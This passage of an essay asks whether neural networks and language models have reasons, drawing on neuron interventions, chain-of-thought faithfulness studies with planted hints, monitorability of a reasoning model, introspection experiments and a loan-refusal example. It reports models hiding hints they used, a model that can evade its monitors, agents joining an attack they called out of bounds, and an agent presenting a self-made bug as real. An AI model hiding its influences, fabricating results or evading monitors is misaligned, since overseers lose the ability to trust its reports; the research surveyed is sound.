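This is weak evidence that the strengths identify the right neurons. Any wrong answer counted as a success, and disrupting a sixth of a layer may be enough to cause one. The paper reports no comparison with disrupting 20 random neurons.

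The other experiment was much harder to pass. Hornischer and Leitgeb chose a digit that the image did not show, took the 20 neurons that most strongly supported it, and set them to m − 5a. They counted a success only if the network then named the chosen digit, which it did about 60 per cent of the time for every digit except 3, 4 and 9. A merely damaged network might name the chosen digit one time in ten. As with the swap from Texas to California, the change produced the particular answer the altered neurons were supposed to support.

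They also trained a network to have "better" reasons by adding a term to the training objective that rewards output neurons for strongly supporting their own digits. The success rate in the harder experiment rose to between 60 and 80 per cent for all ten digits, and accuracy stayed the same. With a moderate amount of noise designed to mislead it, the network was right 78.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.9 per cent for a network trained in the ordinary way. A different version of the added term raised the success rate above 90 per cent for every digit except 2, but didn't make the network more robust to such noise.

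The language-model experiment used a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and sentences from film reviews. The worlds were 1,024 prompts that asked whether a sentence was positive or negative, and the proposition "The sentence is positive" was the set of prompts with the 25 most positive sentences. The test used 500 other sentences. When the model correctly answered "positive", changing the five last-layer neurons that most strongly supported positivity to m − 5a, and setting the five that counted most against it to their averages, flipped the answer to "negative" 97.9 per cent of the time. The corresponding change for negative sentences, which used m − 7a, flipped 98.6 per cent of answers.

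The flips are impressive for so few neurons out of 896 in the layer, but they are easier to produce than the digits because the model had only two options. The last layer is also directly before the output, so these neurons may have more to do with the answer the model is about to give than with what it has detected in the review. A further test is somewhat at odds with this possibility. The researchers asked the model an open question about the film *Titanic*, and raising the neurons for positivity or negativity made its reviews more positive or more negative on average over 100 attempts. To get the negative reviews, they had to set five neurons to 20 times their averages.

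### Whose reason a neuron is

The formulas describe how a rational person would revise her beliefs if she took a neuron's activations as evidence. They do not establish whether the *network* has this reason. Hornischer and Leitgeb describe having a reason for a proposition as a propositional attitude that an agent needs in order to believe the proposition.

In their method, the beliefs that a neuron updates are the researcher's. She chooses the prior, and a different choice changes the strength. In the case of the four applicants, the vector (2, 0, 0, 0) supports default with strength 0.72 if all of them are equally likely. If she gives the first defaulter a probability of 0.4, the second 0.1 and the other two applicants 0.25 each, the strength rises to 0.91. If she swaps the two defaulters' probabilities, it falls to 0.41, although the network is the same in every case. The network also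 does not carry out the update when it processes Ruth's record, because it handles one applicant at a time and the formula adds up activations over all of them.

For the same reason, a strength does not explain any particular output. It describes a neuron's activity over the whole set of worlds, so it is the same for every applicant. If Ruth is the second of the four, the neuron with the vector (2, 0, 0, 0) has an activation of 0 on her record, so it adds nothing to her score, even though it supports "The applicant will default" with strength 0.72.

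The choice of propositions raises the postcode problem again. Since a proposition is just a set of worlds, "missed two payments" and "lives in a certain postcode" are the same proposition if they fit the same past applicants. Every neuron then supports both equally. The researcher can separate them by adding applicants who fit only one description, but she has to think of this herself.

The formulas would also work for things that nobody regards as having reasons. Suppose the bank recorded the number of wet umbrellas in its entrance hall each day and treated these numbers as a vector. The umbrellas would "speak for" the proposition that it rained and would be excellent evidence of it, but the hall would still have no reasons for belief.

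Interventions show how the neurons differ from the umbrellas. Adding umbrellas to the stand doesn't change the weather or anything the hall does, whereas changing the neurons that supported a digit often led the network to output that digit. These neurons carry information and have effects that suit it, the two signs of content that Chalmers describes. So a reasons vector measures evidence for an observer, and an intervention can show that the network uses the same evidence.

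In Ruth's case, the engineers could start with the neurons that most strongly support "The applicant will default", select those that were active on her record, and rerun her case with only those changed. If the refusal became an approval, they would have good evidence about what the model relied on when it refused her. If they could also say which facts about her those neurons stand for, this would come close to a motivating reason in Baum and colleagues' functional sense. It would not be enough for Davidson, because the procedure identifies support for a prediction, not a desire that would make refusing her attractive.

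## What a model says when asked why

The engineers can run such tests because they can change the network's neurons. Ruth can't, but she can ask the bank's agent why it refused her. Suppose it answers, "Because you missed two payments last spring." This answer is a *self-explanation*, a language model's statement of why it gave an output.

We can take the answer as a *report* of what produced the refusal, which is accurate only if the missed payments did produce it. A good report also depends on what happened inside the agent, so that the agent would have answered differently if something else had produced the refusal. Or we can take the answer as a *justification*, which is good if Ruth missed the payments and missing them supports refusing her, whatever happened inside the agent. Or we can take it as a *commitment* and judge it by what the agent does next. The agent should then refuse Ruth's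 brother if he has missed two payments, and defend or withdraw its claim if Ruth challenges it.

Suppose the agent refused Ruth because of her postcode, although she had also missed two payments. If it cites the missed payments when asked why, its answer is a false report of its reason but a decent justification for the refusal. If the agent ignores postcodes from then on and refuses everyone who has missed two payments, it also keeps the commitment it made by giving that answer.

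### Hints planted in questions

To check a model's explanation of its answer, researchers have to know what influenced the answer, and the simplest way is to supply the influence themselves. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed language models a series of example questions in which the right option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and their explanations didn't mention the pattern.

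Those models wrote a *chain of thought*, reasoning text that comes before the answer. Developers have since trained *reasoning models* to write much longer ones. A model's output depends on the text it has already written, so a chain of thought can help produce the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. But it doesn't always help much. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes work by Lanham and colleagues, who cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them. The effect on the answers varied a good deal from task to task. If the answer stays the same after such a change, the text probably didn't produce it.

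In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic planted hints in multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model answers C, but answers B when the researchers add that a professor favours B. The hint evidently changed the answer, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's mentioned it 39 per cent of the time. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints used them more often but mentioned them in less than 2 per cent of cases.

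Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, got a better result. DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. There were 498 questions and six types of hint, all of which pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases a model switched to the answer that the hint suggested, and another language model then judged whether the chain of thought had relied on the hint. By this measure the models acknowledged it 70 per cent of the time. The worst model managed 40 per cent and the best 90, and size made little difference. (Some answers may have changed by chance, in which case there was no influence to acknowledge.)

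DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 per cent here, so three studies of the same model gave 39, 59 and 75 per cent. Young's hints were more explicit than Chen and colleagues', and the judge may have accepted more things as acknowledgements. The score depends heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. For the hint about the professor, a method that began by searching for telltale phrases found acknowledgements in 97 per cent of cases, while the judge found them in 54 per cent. A model might mention that the professor favours B, say it will work the problem out for itself, and then arrive at B, just as the loan officer could admit her grudge against Ruth's brother and deny that it had influenced her.

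Models also acknowledged some influences much more readily than others. The rate was lowest, at 36 per cent, for a hint about their own supposed earlier answer, and highest, at 79 per cent, for a hint presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key. Young cites a sharper contrast from Cornish and Rogers, who found that DeepSeek-R1, when given logical puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints 95 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. So whether a model mentions an influence seems to depend partly on how remarkable the influence is, and not just on whether it affected the answer.

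Ruth would see the agent's letter but not its chain of thought, so she would be worse placed than the researchers. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned it in 93 per cent of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. Young suggests that models recognise a hint's influence and then suppress this. But the prompt told the models to select one answer and did not ask them to explain it, so they may have left out the hint without hiding anything.

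### Reasoning that is harder to read

METR's investigators relied heavily on what OpenAI's agents wrote while attacking Hugging Face. Such text may become less useful. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its model card reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. *Monitorability* is how well an overseer can tell from the chain of thought what a model is doing or planning. It demands less than faithfulness, because a text can leave out much of what produced an answer and still reveal that the agent plans to cheat.

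In its safety overview of Astra, OpenAI concludes that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it concerns Astra's capabilities rather than its usual behavior. OpenAI had seen no evidence of reasoning hidden in ordinary, seemingly unrelated text. It also found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, to violate security and safety restrictions.

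Astra uses a *looped* architecture, which passes activations through the same layers more than once, so the model can do more of its computation before it writes a word. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were alarmed less by Astra's own reasoning than by the precedent, because they feared that other companies would extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. On the causal account, an unwritten belief can be a reason just as a written one can, but an investigator who has only the text is less likely to find it.

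### The wrong account of a right answer

Self-explanations can be wrong even when nobody has planted anything. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and traced how it reached 95. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum, and another computed its last digit from the 6 and the 9. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. It had presumably learned to add from training on sums, and to describe addition from people's explanations of how they do it.

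People also describe processes that did not take place. In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. No one mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in such cases apply general theories about why people prefer one thing to another, which an onlooker could apply just as well. Psychologists call it *confabulation* when someone makes up an explanation without realising it.

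A false report of a reason doesn't show that there was no reason. Being on the right doesn't count in favour of a pair of stockings, so if position alone determined the choice, the shopper had no reason for choosing that pair over the others. But the poisoner in Davidson's example, who has two motives, acts for a reason and may only be wrong about which one.

The same distinction applies to the planted hints. A professor's opinion counts in favour of an answer, so a model that relied on it while aiming to answer correctly may have had a reason that it failed to report. Young also moved the wrong answer to the top of the list of options, which changed only 186 answers. Being first on a list doesn't support an answer, so a model that chose an answer because of its position was more like the shopper.

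Investigators have to look at what produced the output to find out which kind of case it is. Even an accurate report doesn't establish that a system has reasons. A thermostat could accurately display "The room fell below 20 degrees" every time it turned on the heating, but few people would conclude that it had reasons.

### Planted thoughts

If a model explains itself only by applying general theories, its explanations should be no better than those of an outsider who has read the same text. A test of introspection therefore has to give the model something to report that isn't in the text. Lindsey (2026) did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by inserting concepts into the model's activations.

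Lindsey sets four standards for a model's description of its own state:

- *Accuracy*: the description is true.
- *Grounding*: it depends on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description.
- *Internality*: the state influences the description inside the network, and not through text that the model has already written and can read back.
- *Metacognitive representation*: the model represents the fact that it is in this state, as opposed to just blurting out a word that the state brings to mind.

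To plant "dust", for example, Lindsey recorded the model's activations after the request "Tell me about dust", subtracted the average activations for other words, and added the difference to the model's activations while it answered a question about injected thoughts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a later study, used a similar question, which states that half of the trials will contain an injected thought.

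At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injected concept and named it correctly about 20 per cent of the time. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported an injected thought before writing the word for it. In 100 trials with nothing injected, it never reported one. The injections also didn't make it answer yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain its reports. In one failed trial, with "ocean" injected, the model denied detecting any thought but added that the ocean remained calm. Even when it succeeded, it may have made up much of what it wrote about how the thought felt.

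In another experiment, closer to a question about reasons, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and asked the model about it. The model called the word an accident. When he also planted the concept of bread in the activations before that word, the model accepted it as intentional. The model seems to check its earlier internal state to decide whether it meant what it said. A loan officer with practical knowledge in Anscombe's sense doesn't need to check like this. The check can also go wrong, since the model claimed an intention that the researcher had supplied.

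Lindsey gives only indirect evidence of metacognitive representation, and these tests all concern whether a state was *present*. Ruth asked why the agent refused her, which is a question about what caused the refusal. An agent might detect that *missed payments* was active in its network and still only be guessing that this led to the refusal.

### What a model can put into words

A model may be unable to report some of its internal states. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the states that a model can report. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated how a small change in a layer's activations would affect the chance of the model writing that word, now or later, averaged over a thousand texts. This gives each word a direction in the layer's activation space. Combining a few of these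 directions at a time gives a set of points they call the *J-space*, after the Jacobian, the table of numbers that records such effects.

When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the direction for "soccer" was active inside the model before it answered. When they replaced that direction with the one for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across many categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 88 per cent of the time.

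The researchers then split the model's fuller representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation, but swapping it worked 59 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for the part outside. Most of what the model represents about a concept therefore contributes very little to its reports.

The contents of a model's J-space can affect what the model does. In one test, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo. But when it had to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish.

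Suppose someone asks the model, without any swap, why it continued in Spanish. It can truthfully answer that the passage was in Spanish, and that is the right consideration to cite. But the state it reports from did not keep the continuation in Spanish, since changing that state does not change the continuation. Alice's desire to send e-mail may likewise not have caused her action.

Asking a question can also change which states are active. The model could break lines of text at roughly the right width without any number being active in the J-space. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared there, and the model answered correctly. Likewise, Ruth's question could bring her missed payments into the agent's J-space even if they had played no part there when the agent made its decision.

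According to Anthropic's summary of the research, the J-space is not involved in most of what a model does, such as speaking fluently and recalling simple facts, but it matters more when the model has to reason in steps. For example, to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Claude has to work out that the animal is a spider, and swapping "spider" for "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. If the agent weighed Ruth's missed payments against her twenty years as a customer in this way, it has some chance of reporting correctly what it did. If it responded automatically to something in her file, its report probably comes from some other process.

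The method finds only concepts that the model can express in a single unit of its vocabulary, and it lists the active words without showing how they fit together. For example, a list that contains "missed", "payments" and "refuse" doesn't show whether the missed payments were the reason for the refusal.

### Judging the argument instead

Given this evidence, one might judge self-explanations as justifications rather than as reports. A mathematics teacher marks a proof by checking whether each line follows, and doesn't need to know how the student found it. Claude's account of carrying the 1 misdescribes how it did the sum, but it shows that 36 and 59 make 95, and anyone can check it. Babic and colleagues think that people need justifications more than explanations, but doubt that a machine should write the justifications. One could still apply their standard to whatever the agent writes,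 and ask only whether two missed payments are good grounds for refusing Ruth.

The objection is that this proposal leaves out what caused the refusal. Ruth asked why the agent refused her, and a good argument for refusing her doesn't answer that. Davidson's officer had two reasons to refuse but acted on only one. Ruth needs to know why she was refused, even if a defender of the proposal could say she should have asked whether the refusal was fair, because what she can do about it depends on the reason. If the agent refused her because of her postcode, a year of punctual payments won't get her the loan.

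The more easily a model can argue for the opposite answer, the weaker the proposal is. Gurnee and colleagues found out which of two outcomes Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, and then began its reply by choosing the other one. In 88 per cent of cases the model went on to argue for their choice. Right after that choice, the word "but" was strongly active in its J-space, though the model almost never wrote the objection. When they began the reply with a factual error or another obvious mistake, the model argued for it only 3 per cent of the time.

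So judging a self-explanation by its content works well when the facts allow only one answer, as in arithmetic, but badly when there are reasonable arguments on both sides, because a model can then argue well for a choice it didn't make. Ruth's case has reasonable arguments on both sides, since she missed payments but has a long record as a customer.

### Being held to a reason

In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Peters argues that when people state their reasons, they not only describe the past but often go on to regulate their conduct to fit what they have said. Suppose the officer tells Ruth that she refuses anyone who has missed two payments. The officer, her manager and Ruth can then judge the officer's next decision by that standard. Even if the officer was wrong about what moved her on Tuesday, her explanation may become true of her later decisions.

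Peters concludes that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than AI decisions, contrary to Zerilli's argument from parity. AI explanation systems don't regulate themselves to match the explanations they give. They may also mislead people, because when an explanation sounds like a human officer's, people tend to expect the same consistency from the system.

This seems clearly right about a tool like LIME, whose weights have no effect on the model's next decision. But regulation doesn't make the officer's report about Tuesday more accurate, since nothing she does later can change what caused that refusal. It mostly benefits people like Ruth's brother, who can predict how the officer will treat him and complain if she treats him differently.

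Commitment is also central to Robert Brandom's account of giving reasons. A parrot that squawks "That's red" whenever it sees something red doesn't commit itself to anything, not even to the thing being coloured. If Brandom is right, we can tell whether a model gives reasons by seeing whether people can hold it to what it says, without having to find beliefs in its activations.

Muhammad tried this with Claude Sonnet's short answer about banning AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Muhammad pushed the discussion into more morally loaded terms in one probe, and in another asked Claude to suppose that an empirical finding contradicted one of its optimistic premises. Claude remained coherent and could talk about revising its position, but it did not clearly take responsibility for withdrawing what it had said. Muhammad concludes that such explanations are tools people can use to give one another reasons,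 and that language models are not yet unambiguous participants in that exchange. The test covered only one answer from one model, and many people also have trouble admitting that they have changed their minds.

Ruth's brother will care more about what the agent does than about how it discusses its commitments. Young's results contain some indirect evidence on this. One type of hint falsely told the models that they had given a particular answer in a previous conversation, and in 650 of 5,976 runs, or about 11 per cent, they switched to that answer. Even if some of these switches happened by chance, the result suggests that models tend to stay consistent with what they have supposedly said before. However, the models had no means of checking the claim, whereas an officer who learned that she had never made a promise would no longer feel bound by it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are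 evidence against any strong tendency to stay consistent, since many of them wrote that the attack was out of bounds and took part anyway.

Gurnee and colleagues offer the best evidence that the principles a model states can shape its conduct. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks to ask questions such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" They trained the model to answer by reflecting on the ethical principles that applied, but did not train it to act on them. Afterwards they tested it without interruptions.

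In one test, the model had to continue as an agent that had searched for software bugs, found none, and created one itself. The researchers scored its progress summaries from 0, for admitting the fabrication, to 1, for presenting the bug as real. The training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. In another test, the model's instructions were to deceive the user, for instance by exaggerating legal risks to earn higher fees, and the training lowered its deception score from 0.38 to 0.05. When the researchers suppressed directions for words related to ethics and reflection in the trained model's J-space, the scores rose to 0.22 in the first test and 0.23 in the second.

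So what a model is disposed to say about its principles can affect what it does when nobody asks. But the effect came from training, so it is more like a good upbringing than like keeping one's word. Telling Ruth why it refused her doesn't change the agent's weights, so only a record of its answer could regulate its next decision.

The bank could test whether this happens by having the agent decide Ruth's case and then her brother's many times, asking for its reason between the two decisions on half of the runs. If the agent applied its rule about missed payments more strictly on those runs, then giving a reason would be regulating its conduct, as Peters thinks it does for people. If stating the rule made no difference, Ruth's brother would do better to use the letter to hold the bank to the rule, since the bank can keep a copy and a court can ask why it didn't apply the same rule to him.
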